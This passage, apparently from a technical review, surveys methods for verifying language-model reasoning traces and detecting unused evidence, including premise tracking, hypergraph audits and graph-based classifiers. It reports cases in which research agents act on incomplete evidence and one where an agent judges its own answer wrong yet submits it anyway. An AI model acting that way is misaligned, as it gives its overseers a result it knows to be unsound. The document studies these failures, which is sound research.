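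The method made models much better at identifying these errors in wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 70B correctly labelled 12% of accumulation errors when it read the full trace and 57.5% when it used premises. GPT-4o went from 13.2% to 44.9%. Both models also accepted fewer correct steps, with Llama falling from 96.8% to 88.8% and GPT-4o from 95.8% to 94.2%. Some of the improvement may come from naming errors correctly rather than detecting more of them, because an accumulation error flagged as an ordinary mistake counted as a miss. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand, they found problems with the error labels in five.

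Leaving out a premise is worse than including an unnecessary one, because the verifier then lacks information needed to confirm the step. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each pair of steps separately, but the models often counted indirect dependencies as premises. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which describes a tool for people diagnosing reasoning errors, uses GPT-5 to pick minimal premises from the whole preceding context.

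A step may also be uncertain rather than simply right or wrong. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, keep each step as a premise for later ones with a probability equal to its own entailment score. Their method, ARES, simulates many passes through the trace. In each pass it randomly keeps or drops steps according to their scores, and then it averages the results:

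score of step k = (1/N) × Σ E(premises kept in pass i, step k)

N is the number of passes, and E is the entailment model's probability that the premises establish the step. Suppose the model gives step 3 of the outage trace a probability of 0.1, and gives step 4 a probability of 0.8 when step 3 is among the premises and 0.1 when it isn't. Step 4 then scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, compared with 0.8 from a checker that always includes step 3 among the premises.

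For a ten-step trace, 265 passes bring every estimate to within 0.1 of its exact value with 90% confidence. The "guarantees" in the title cover only this sampling error. If the entailment model misjudges a step, running more passes gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

ARES works best on chains designed to contain inherited errors. You et al. wrote puzzles with rules such as "H3 → AZ" and removed one rule, so that every conclusion depending on it lost its support. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 0.903 (macro-F1) on these puzzles, against 0.628 for an LLM judge. On PRMBench, which contains altered solutions to maths problems, the scores were 0.640 and 0.643. On DeltaBench's long reasoning traces, ARES scored 0.708 and the judge 0.381, but a simpler check of each step against all earlier steps scored 0.699. You et al. explain that errors propagate less in natural traces and that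 annotators do not always mark the steps that inherit them. A method gets no credit for detecting inherited errors that are left unmarked.

Premise tracking also changes which rules for combining step scores work. You et al. had each method choose between an original PRMBench solution and its altered version. The simpler check chose correctly 79% of the time when it averaged the step scores, but only 24% when it used the last step's score. ARES chose correctly 73% of the time with the average and 66% with the last step's score. The last step's score is a poor guide to the whole solution if the verifier has assumed that every earlier step is correct.

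In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) go further and rewrite the whole argument of a mathematical proof. A language model divides the proof into modules, each with its premises, conclusion and a short proof in ordinary language. The model then checks each module, assuming that the other modules used in it are correct. In one example, an earlier lemma proved that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later module used this lemma as if it proved that all the set's nonzero numbers have the same sign, and the check caught the error.

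On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of faulty steps both with this method and when judging steps directly, but it raised fewer false alarms with the method. The method also found more of the known errors in 100 research papers, which are much longer. Both approaches combined up to eight runs and counted a step as faulty if any run flagged it, so additional runs found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

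### The hypergraph audit

Many steps need several earlier ones jointly. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, represent this with a *hypergraph*, a diagram in which an arrow can start from a set of steps. The question and any supplied evidence form item S1, and the steps of the trace follow as S2, S3 and so on. The audit works as follows:

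1. Take each set of one or two earlier items and have a language model label its relation to each later step. The label is *entailment* if the set establishes the step, *implied* if it only makes the step plausible, *neutral* if it gives too little support, and *contradiction* if the two can't both be true.
2. Prune the arrows. Discard neutral ones and set contradictions aside as evidence against the step. Drop an implied arrow if its nearest premise is three or more positions back, and drop pairs that add nothing to one of their members.
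3. Search backward from each step. Any one premise set is enough (OR), but every member of that set must itself trace back to S1 (AND).
4. Label the step *supported* if the search succeeds, *unsupported* if arrows lead to the step but none traces back completely, and *orphan* if no usable arrow leads to it. A contradicted step also fails.

The language model makes only the judgements in stage 1, and ordinary code does the rest. A four-step trace requires up to 20 of these judgements, and a twenty-step trace up to 1,540.

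On the outage trace, the audit might produce this:

| Step | Arrows left after pruning | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1: update went in on the 10th | Entailment from S1 | Supported |
| 2: outage two days later | Entailment from S1 | Supported |
| 3: such faults take days | None | Orphan |
| 4: update caused the outage | Implied from step 3 | Unsupported |

The audit rejects step 4 for the right reason, but the result is fragile. Suppose step 3 is deleted and the language model rates the conclusion as plausible given steps 1 and 2, because the outage followed the update. Step 4 then has an implied arrow from two supported steps, so it passes. The same arrow would have made step 4 pass in the original trace too, because a step needs only one grounded premise set.

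Only a contradiction could now keep the wrong conclusion from being accepted. S1 includes E3, the server that failed without the update, but E3 doesn't strictly contradict step 4. A language model that followed the prompt exactly could therefore accept the conclusion. The trace may lack global sufficiency even when every label is right.

### Results in mathematics and medicine

Kohli and colleagues tested the audit on 100 traces from Hard2Verify, with 916 steps, and on UroReason, a new benchmark of 40 real cases from paediatric urology. For each UroReason case, a small model, Qwen3-4B, recommended the next clinical step and wrote out its reasoning. Two physicians labelled the 305 reasoning steps and approved 160. The other 145 counted as bad, 74 because they were incorrect and 71 because they were vague, hedged or only partly true.

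Four open-weight models served both as direct judges and as the source of the audit's labels. The table shows their results on UroReason, along with those of two commercial models used only as judges.

| Model | Role | Good steps accepted | Bad steps rejected | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Judge | 95.0% | 20.7% | 0.58 | 0.340 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Audit | 52.5% | 64.1% | 0.58 | 0.577 |
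| GPT-OSS-20B | Judge | 97.5% | 10.3% | 0.54 | 0.187 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Audit | 56.3% | 58.6% | 0.57 | 0.574 |
| Gemma 4 | Judge | 98.8% | 22.8% | 0.61 | 0.370 |
| Gemma 4 | Audit | 51.9% | 60.7% | 0.56 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-30B | Judge | 95.6% | 4.1% | 0.50 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-30B | Audit | 59.4% | 51.0% | 0.55 | 0.549 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Judge | 81.9% | 43.4% | 0.63 | 0.568 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge | 90.0% | 40.7% | 0.65 | 0.560 |

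When asked to judge steps directly, the open-weight models accepted nearly all of them. Qwen3-30B rejected about six of the 145 bad steps. Its prompt did not mention vague or partly true steps, which may explain some of the misses. But it must have accepted at least 68 of the 74 incorrect steps. Other work has found LLM judges unreliable in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

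Inside the audit, Qwen3-30B's balanced F1 rose from 0.079 to 0.549, and Kohli and colleagues conclude that the audit is a more reliable signal than direct judging. But balanced F1 penalises lopsided verifiers so heavily that a model can raise its score a great deal by rejecting more steps, even if it gets no better at telling good steps from bad. Balanced accuracy rewards this less, and by that measure Qwen3-30B improved from 0.50 to 0.55, GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 0.58, and Gemma 4 fell from 0.61 to 0.56. The audit made the models much stricter, but there is little evidence that it made them more discerning. A comparison at a fixed false-alarm rate, like the one Nie and colleagues ran, would show whether it did.

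The audit's best balanced F1, 0.577, is not far above the 0.5 of a coin flip and is almost the same as GPT-5.4-mini's 0.568. With only 305 steps, a difference of 0.009 could easily be chance. At its best setting, the audit flags about 169 steps, of which 93 (55%) are bad. A random sample of 169 steps would contain about 80 bad ones. GPT-5.4-mini flags about 92 steps, of which 63 (68%) are bad. Across the four models, the audit rejected 41–48% of the steps that physicians had approved.

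In mathematics, the strongest direct judges did better than the audit. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored a balanced F1 of 0.724 as a direct judge, compared with 0.676 for the best version of the audit, which used Gemma 4. The audit raised the scores of the two weaker open-weight models but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.684 to 0.633.

The direct judges may also have had too few tokens to reason fully, because Kohli and colleagues limited the open-weight models to 4,096 output tokens (words or parts of words). Pandit and colleagues allowed about 32,000 and recorded higher scores for direct judging on the full benchmark: 0.746 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.619 for a Qwen3-30B model, compared with 0.684 and 0.465 in Kohli and colleagues' tests. The samples differ, and the Qwen versions may too, but the gaps are large enough to cast doubt on the audit's advantage over weak judges in mathematics.

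### Orphans and broken chains

In the audit's medical traces, 38–46% of steps were orphans and only 6–10% were unsupported. In mathematics, 26–32% were orphans and 23–33% were unsupported. Kohli and colleagues infer that clinical traces often include plausible claims that aren't connected to the case, while mathematical traces more often contain a derivation that fails partway.

One UroReason trace concerned a patient with recent testicular pain, a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. Its final step advised against further imaging or referral to a surgeon, which the physicians marked as wrong because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound. The audit labelled the advice unsupported because, although three pairs of earlier steps led to it, none of those steps traced back to the case notes. However, the audit also classed as an orphan a step the physicians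 had approved, which concluded that an emergency was unlikely because the patient had no fever or sudden severe pain. It passed another step that they had found too vague.

The pruning rule may itself create orphans. As published, it makes no exception for the case notes, which always come first, so from S4 onward any step that the notes make plausible but do not establish loses its implied arrow from them. This would affect medicine more than mathematics, because the clinical traces relied more on implied support. Some orphans may also be ordinary medical knowledge that the trace didn't need to derive. The audit can't recognise such knowledge, because it checks steps only against the trace and the case notes. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reliable medical verification has to draw on authoritative clinical evidence.

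### Wrong arrows

All of these methods depend on models connecting the reasoning steps correctly. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested this on 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, where the correct graph of these connections is known. When models received the correct steps and only had to connect them, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.986 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.899. When they had to write the steps as well, GPT-5 recovered 81% of the correct connections and Llama 61%. Llama's recovery rate was 78% on two-step questions but only 34% on four-step ones, and 35% where two separate lines of reasoning merged.

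The first test is closer to a verifier's task, because a verifier also receives existing steps. But the steps in that test were tidy sub-questions with correct answers, and the sentences in a real trace are messier. Even in that easier test, 19% of Llama's graphs replaced a correct connection with a shortcut, often straight to the final answer. In the outage trace, a shortcut from step 2 to step 4 would skip step 3, the only place where support is missing.

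Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong arrows on a method that answers a question by passing possible answers along the graph. They selected 446 questions for which Llama had drawn a well-formed graph with at least one wrong arrow, so checking that the graph was well formed would not have caught these errors. The method's answer score (F1) was 0.657 with the correct arrows and 0.599 with Llama's. When the model only read the arrows as part of its prompt, the score barely changed, from 0.622 to 0.620. An audit that searches the graph is more like the method that passes answers along it.

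## Detecting evidence that was given or gathered but not used

A support check starts from a step and looks for evidence behind it. To find neglect, a verifier has to work in the other direction, taking each item of evidence and asking whether the trace used it. In the grid that Chu and colleagues' method might fill in for the outage trace, the column for the voltage drop (E4) contains only zeros. That might seem enough to catch the omission, but a log showing normal disk space would also produce a column of zeros, and a good trace could leave that log out. The verifier therefore needs a list of what the trace should have used. (GRACE's "evidence neglect" label doesn't, because it mainly covers steps that wrongly call information missing.)

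Researchers have built such lists from the facts a good answer requires, from everything an agent gathered, and from the two sides of a debate. The choice of list changes the score. Suppose the outage evidence included the disk log as a fifth item, E5:

| List | Items on the list | Items the trace used |
|---|---|---|
| Facts a good answer requires | E1, E2, E3, E4 | 2 of 4 |
| Everything gathered | E1 to E5 | 2 of 5 |
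| Both sides of the question | One argument for blaming the update, one against | 1 of 2 |

If the list included all the evidence gathered, a better trace that used E1 to E4 and sensibly ignored the disk log would still lose a mark.

The verifier also needs complete records. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) states the rule that a missing record doesn't show that the thing itself was absent. For example, if nobody logged what an agent received, an auditor can't show that an item was missing from its input. Similarly, an edited reasoning trace can't show that a model failed to consider the voltage drop, because the published version may leave out the sentence where it did.

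### Lists of required facts

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, built lists for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Four language models wrote down the facts that help to derive each correct answer. A program grouped similar facts and kept the most central one from each group, which produced about 112,000 facts in all. Another model then compared each trace with the list for its question:

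knowledge precision = correct facts in the trace / all facts in the trace

knowledge recall = listed facts in the trace / all listed facts

Low recall indicates neglected evidence, and recall was lower for wrong answers than for right ones in all 13 models that Hwang and colleagues tested. It was 92.8% on right answers and 85.7% on wrong ones for Qwen2.5-32B, and 75.8% and 49.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. However, precision fell further than recall in every model, so incorrect facts were a stronger sign of a wrong answer than missing ones. Part of the fall in recall may come from how the lists were made. The models that wrote them were looking for facts that lead to the correct option, and those facts are less likely to appear in a trace that supports another option.

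A low recall score doesn't prove that anything is wrong. When Mistral-7B answered correctly, its traces left out a fifth of the listed facts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer doesn't have to use every fact. One of their training methods favours correct traces with the lowest recall, to make reasoning shorter. The number of groups was also set at two more than the average number of facts, so some listed facts were probably never essential.

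A list of required evidence can be stricter for agents that take actions. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, wrote 656 cases, most of which specify the evidence an agent must obtain before it acts. For instance, before refunding a charge, the agent must establish that the charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count. A fixed program, not an LLM judge, replays the agent's log and checks each requirement.

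Recent models did well when they only had to judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, was right in 97.7% of these cases. It succeeded in only 63.4% of cases where it had to investigate and then correctly do nothing, and in 60.3% of those requiring a single action. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, scored 96.5%, 65.7% and 52.7% on the same three kinds of case. In many failures, the model stopped investigating early or acted before the evidence was complete. Lin and colleagues point out that the log records what information was available to the agent, but not what the model relied on.

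An agent can also fail to open the most useful source. In *DataTrace* (2026), agents look for the causes of faults in data systems, and in one test the incident tracker contains a strong clue. GPT-4o mini read the tracker 7% of the time and GPT-5 mini never did. When an agent doesn't open the tracker, a list of everything it gathered will leave the tracker out. The benchmark also scores how many of the reference steps an agent reached and how many it justified in its reasoning. Agents consistently reached more steps than they justified, with a gap of 0.23 for the weakest model and 0.11 for GPT-5.

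### Arguments on both sides

For a disputed question, a verifier can check whether an answer is one-sided without knowing which facts matter. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which browse the web and write long cited reports. The audit used debate questions whose wording favoured one side. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each as for, against or neutral towards that side. An answer counted as one-sided if it had no statements for that side or none against it.

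By this measure, 54.7% of the answers GPT-5's deep research mode gave to debate questions were one-sided, compared with 63.1% for YouChat's and 94.8% for Copilot's. The deep research modes were, however, less overconfident than ordinary AI search.

The test is easy to pass, since an answer with ten arguments for and one weak argument against counts as balanced. In the outage trace, adding "although servers sometimes fail for other reasons" would be enough, even with E3 and E4 still unused. The measure is also computed from the answer alone, so it doesn't distinguish a system that found opposing arguments and dropped them from one that never found any. On a question with a well-established answer, a one-sided reply may be the right one.

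Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their LLM judge with people on two related tasks. The correlation was 0.72 for how confident an answer sounded and 0.62 for whether a source supported a statement. Neither figure covers the for-and-against labels that determine one-sidedness.

### Everything the agent gathered

In the largest study of unused evidence, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran research agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. They counted every result an agent received as evidence it could have used. In four domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a known workflow. In three others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, it had to form and test hypotheses. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, required strategic search.

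To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues turned a sample of 626 traces into graphs. All the traces came from agents that write out their thoughts between tool calls. The procedure had three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, commitments and final answers. It had to label every tool output as evidence.
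2. In a second pass, it drew arrows between the labelled items, for example from a hypothesis to its test, from evidence to the judgement it informed, or from an old hypothesis to an updated one. Each label and arrow needed a supporting quotation.
3. A program compared the graphs with templates of good and bad reasoning. *Unused evidence* is a result with no arrow leading from it. An *untested claim* is a hypothesis with no arrow to a test. *Revision after refutation* requires evidence that leads to a new hypothesis.

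The agents left evidence unused in 68% of traces and made untested claims in 53%. They revised a hypothesis after it was refuted in only 26% of traces, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically.

Three experts reviewed the annotations on 25 of the traces. They agreed with Claude 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.07, because they marked nearly everything correct and would often have agreed by chance. A version of kappa that adjusts for such lopsided labels was 0.85.

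These figures suggest that the labels and arrows Claude drew were mostly right. But identifying unused evidence depends on the arrows Claude didn't draw. The reviewers appear to have judged only whether existing items were correct, and if so, their high agreement is weak evidence of how many arrows were missing. Some probably were, because Claude was instructed to omit an arrow whenever it was uncertain. The second pass also used windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a result that the agent used much later.

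### Fault or silence?

The unused-evidence rate was 82% in workflow domains, 66% in strategic planning and 60% in hypothesis-driven domains. Agents did best on well-specified workflow tasks, so this order would be strange if the measure mainly detected bad reasoning.

A likely explanation is that the rules allowed arrows from evidence to a hypothesis, a judgement or a commitment, but not to the next test. If an agent lists the files in a folder, sees the one it needs and opens it without comment, it has used the result, but the graph can't show this. A message confirming that a file was saved also counts as evidence, though there is usually nothing to say about it. Results like these are common in routine work, so the template probably often matches cases where the agent did nothing wrong.

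The denominator also makes the problem look larger than it may be. The 68% is a share of traces, and a single unused result is apparently enough for a trace to count. If 5% of results went unused, independently of one another, a trace with 22 results would have a 68% chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.95^22 ≈ 0.68

Agents could call the model 20 to 40 times per task, so 22 results is plausible. The share of individual results left unused would be more informative, especially if it excluded routine confirmations.

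The study examined reasoning patterns independently of whether answers were correct, but its appendix allows a rough comparison between models to see whether unused evidence predicts failure. The last row of the table below is the plain average of the task scores over 17 combinations of task type and difficulty, for agents that wrote out their thoughts.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
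|---|---|---|---|
| Unused evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Average task score | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The best model left evidence unused in the most traces, and the worst model in the fewest. GPT-OSS-120B often produced malformed tool calls, so it may have gathered fewer results to ignore. Revision after refutation follows the expected order, so it is a more promising sign of good reasoning, although three models are too few to establish a trend. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task would be a much better test.

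The study's text and tables also give different rates. The appendix text reports an unused-evidence rate of 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, and rates of revision after refutation of 4% and 1%. The table is probably correct, because its revision rates average close to the 26% reported in the main text.

Some unused evidence does reflect serious faults. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. It retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the correct answer and mentioned the list twice. It then simulated a structure with only 16 carbon atoms, which can't have been on a list of molecules with 18. A check for whether the agent mentioned the evidence would have passed this trace, but the graph flagged it.

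The template can also miss evidence that an agent discusses and then overrides. In another trace, Claude noted that a signal came from six hydrogen atoms in the simulated spectrum but only three in the measured one. It concluded that its proposed structure was wrong, then submitted that structure anyway. The result still counts as used because it has an arrow to a judgement. Ríos-García and colleagues have a separate template for contradictions left unrepaired, which matched 23% of Claude's traces.

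Newer models have since replaced all three models in the study, so its percentages don't describe current agents. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still act on incomplete evidence, but their study measured whether agents obtained the evidence, not whether they used it.

### Replaying investigations

An audit of ordinary traces can find a result that seems unused, but it can't easily establish what the agent should have concluded from it. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* by building artificial organisms whose workings they knew completely. Each organism has 20 invented genes, three external signals and three measurable traits, and one gene or signal has a hidden fault. An agent can run up to 31 experiments and must then name the fault before trying to repair the organism.

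Agents were better at repairing organisms than at explaining them. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but identified the fault in only 55%. Running more experiments didn't seem to improve diagnosis. Sessions with more experiments than usual for their model had a diagnosis rate of 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the rest.

Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault and experiment, so they knew which results should have mattered. They call a result *discriminating* if it would differ between the true fault and another fault that fits the initial symptoms. On the 43 organisms where such results were available, agents obtained at least one in 91% of sessions. In those sessions, they typically ran another 16 experiments before giving a diagnosis, but the diagnosis was right only 30% of the time.

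The gap between 91% and 30% overstates how often agents ignored sufficient evidence. A session counts towards the 91% if one result rules out one alternative, but organisms with any alternatives averaged 2.3. Some agents may have used that result correctly and still had more than one possible fault left.

The replay experiment avoids this problem. For each of the 43 organisms, Gogleva and colleagues took the log of a real investigation, cut it off just before the diagnosis, and gave it to seven models with varying amounts of help. They also tested the models on single results taken out of context.

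| What the model received | Accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| One discriminating result, two possible causes, and what each cause predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
| Full log, two possible causes, and what each predicts | 0.88–1.00 |
| Full log and two possible causes | 0.51–0.74 |
| Full log only | 0.37–0.77 |

Accuracy stayed high when the decisive result was buried in the log, so finding it was not the main difficulty. Accuracy fell when the models had to work out for themselves what results each cause would produce. With two causes to choose from, the weakest model did no better than chance. The same drop appeared with logs from a different model.

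Lin and colleagues found that agents usually carried out a single action correctly once they had the required evidence. This may be because a refund policy states what makes a charge eligible, whereas in the artificial organisms a model has to work out what a fault in one gene would do to the rest of the network.

The finding means that evidence can appear in the reasoning without affecting the conclusion as it should. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments and still concluded that the fault was in G008. If it had commented on each of the three results, a check for unused evidence would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, a verifier would have to work out what each explanation predicts, which the models in the replay had difficulty doing.

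Models also made the opposite mistake of drawing conclusions from uninformative results. When both causes predicted nearly the same reading, models recognised that the result was uninformative in only 30–53% of cases, and usually chose the cause whose prediction was slightly closer. A verifier that penalised agents for every result they didn't interpret could make this worse.

### Making agents log their evidence

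Developers can make an agent record how it uses its evidence, so that they don't have to reconstruct this later. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a set of tools for keeping such a record, called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and a reason. To change that probability, it must attach a piece of evidence, state whether the evidence supports or refutes the hypothesis, and certify that the result is reliable. It can mark the hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. The log keeps every entry, so a reader can trace each change in probability to a particular result.

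In a materials-science task, an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. With the protocol, the same model followed 78% of its evidence entries with a belief update. The difference is partly due to the protocol's design, because agents using it update their beliefs by attaching evidence, and the planning agent had no tool for this. The comparison used three runs per agent and measured how the agents spent their steps, but did not test whether the protocol led to better conclusions.

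The agent also judges its own evidence. Across three research tasks, it never overturned a hypothesis it had initially rated above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that those hypotheses may have deserved their high ratings, or the agent may not have tested them severely enough. Weaker models used the protocol less fully. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

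The protocol controls changes of belief, so it doesn't cover evidence that an agent leaves out. In the outage case, an agent could start by giving "the update caused the outage" a probability of 0.5, attach E1 and E2, raise the probability to 0.8 and mark the hypothesis as supported. The log would show why the agent reached that conclusion, but the rules wouldn't require it to attach E3 or E4.

*LEDGER* (2026) describes a program that runs alongside an unmodified agent and builds a graph from its messages, tool calls and files. Comparing an independent record like this with the agent's own log would show which results the agent received but never attached. Someone would still have to decide which of those results mattered.

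Agents can also list what they have yet to find out. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), an agent keeps a list of missing information and a list of conclusions paired with the records that support them, and carries both from turn to turn. A verifier can check the first list at the end, since any remaining entry is a known gap. But an agent won't list evidence it doesn't realize it needs, such as voltage records when it hasn't thought of a power failure.

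There is some direct evidence that keeping records does little to help an agent use evidence it has overlooked. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, gave agents scientific datasets and asked them to explain the process behind the observations. They scored each explanation by how often it implied the right direction of change under conditions the agent hadn't seen. On 40 tasks, telling agents to record their findings, the supporting evidence and what might disprove each finding raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 1.9 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively. Giving them summaries of how the responses varied across conditions raised both scores by 10 points.

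The summaries contained no new observations, so the agents could have found the same relationships themselves. Xie and colleagues conclude that structured records help agents retain findings but cannot make up for evidence the agents have missed. Even with the summaries, the agents' explanations scored below a reference description of the true mechanism, so finding the relevant evidence was only part of the difficulty.

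## What the shape of the reasoning reveals without reading the text

Support graphs and the graphs of research agents' traces both depend on what each step states, because a language model has to read two steps to decide whether one supports the other. Some researchers have asked how much the shape of a trace reveals by itself. They turn the trace into a graph, discard the words, and keep the nodes, the arrows and sometimes a type for each arrow. They then test whether a program can predict from these whether the answer is correct or which steps are faulty.

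The outage trace might become four nodes in a row, joined by arrows of the types "background", "observation" and "inference". Nothing in that graph mentions updates, servers or voltage. The usual features are these:

| Feature | In the graph | What it might indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | A long path from the first node | Sustained reasoning, or overthinking |
| Branching | Several arrows leave one node | Splitting a problem into parts, or indecision |
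| Merging | Several arrows enter one node | Combining results, or combining too many at once |
| Backtracking | A new branch starts from an earlier node | Correcting a mistake, or being lost |
| Repetition | Two nodes hold the same content | Checking, or wasted effort |
| Position | How far through the trace a node comes | Early planning, or a late guess |

Since each feature could be a good or a bad sign, researchers train a classifier on traces with known outcomes. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 arrange traces as trees and label each new thought as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. They used equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so guessing would score 50%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the tree-based classifier scored 67–74% for traces from five models. Predicting from trace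 length alone scored 61–70%, because wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. The trees improved on length by 7–15 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but by less than 2 points on coding problems.

### How CoT2Graph works

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes CoT2Graph, a method that can show two lines of reasoning joining or a return to an earlier result, neither of which a tree can show.

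1. **Segmentation.** A program cuts the trace at words such as "Therefore", "Wait" and "However", and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. Traces from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 62 steps.
2. **Arrows.** Llama-3.1-8B reads every pair of steps and labels the relation from the earlier to the later one as inference, background information, observation, meta-reflection (planning or checking), repetition or none. It also rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10. A 62-step trace has 1,891 pairs.
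3. **Merging.** The program fuses repeated steps into one node and redirects their arrows, which can create loops.
4. **Features.** Each node gets six numbers. For node i of n, with a arrows coming in and b going out, they are i, i/n, a/n, b/n, a − b and a/(b + 1). Step 3 of the outage trace would become 3, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5.
5. **Prediction.** A graph neural network updates each node's numbers using those of the nodes with arrows into it, and does this twice. It then averages over the nodes and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct.

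The table shows the accuracy of these predictions on GPQA. The last column is an estimate of the lowest accuracy a program could get by always predicting the more common outcome.

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Jiang and colleagues' trees | CoT2Graph | Always the common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% | at least 59% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% | at least 53% |
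| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% | at least 59% |

The share of correct answers has to be estimated because Banfi and colleagues do not report it, and the accuracies mean little without it. They report macro-F1 scores of 62.0, 58.2 and 51.5 for the three models. On the 7B DeepSeek model, CoT2Graph's accuracy of 70.5% and macro-F1 of 62.0 are possible together only if one outcome made up between about 59% and 88% of the test traces. CoT2Graph therefore beats always guessing the more common outcome by at most about 11 points, and it could do worse.

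Even so, the network found some signal. Whatever the share was, the same two figures imply that the average of its accuracy on correct traces and its accuracy on incorrect traces was at least about 61% for the 7B DeepSeek model. For MiMo, it was at least about 51%, barely above chance.

### How much of the signal is shape?

The network receives no text, but Llama used the text to assign the arrow types. When Banfi and colleagues gave every arrow the same type, accuracy on the 7B DeepSeek traces fell from 70.5% to 66.1%, almost the same as using length alone. Removing only the "inference" type lowered it to 63.0%. These figures varied by several points between random splits of the data, but they suggest that most of the gain over length comes from Llama's content-based labels and very little from the bare pattern of nodes and arrows.

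Llama's labels seem fairly good. They matched the majority label of three annotators (two people and a Claude model) on 85.3% of 95 arrows, though those arrows came from only three traces.

CoT2Graph was more useful for choosing among several answers to the same question. Given five answers to each MMLU-Pro question, it chose a correct one 54.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a model trained to score whole answers, 47.1% for a process reward model, and 43.2% expected from picking at random. This is a better test than the GPQA one because the difficulty of the question is the same for all five answers. The test set had only about 180 questions, so CoT2Graph's lead over the whole-answer model was about seven questions.

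### Redundant steps and hallucinated steps

Banfi and colleagues also trained a network to classify individual steps. GPT-5 Mini supplied the reference labels, marking each step as relevant, redundant or irrelevant, and separately as correct, partially hallucinated or hallucinated. "Hallucinated" covered any error in a step, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim.

| Reference label | Steps the network classified correctly |
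|---|---|
| Relevant | 65.2% |
| Redundant | 66.5% |
| Partially hallucinated | 7.0% |
| Hallucinated | 7.9% |

They conclude that the graph shows redundancy, which is a relation between steps, but not hallucination, which is a fault inside a step. This is plausible, since a wrong date can have exactly the same connections as a right one.

The numbers are weaker evidence for it than they look. With three labels, random guessing would identify a third of the hallucinated steps. A network that finds only 8% must be giving nearly every step another label, most likely "correct", as networks tend to do when errors are rare in their training data. Banfi and colleagues do not report the frequency of each label or the rate of false alarms. The graph would contain a faint signal if the network flagged 8% of hallucinated steps and 1% of correct ones, but no signal if it flagged 8% of both.

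The reference labels may also be unreliable, because the annotators checked the arrows but not GPT-5 Mini's verdicts on hallucination, and language models often miss errors in steps, as earlier sections showed. Redundancy is easier to predict, because Llama had already marked which steps repeat one another and GPT-5 Mini was asked much the same thing.

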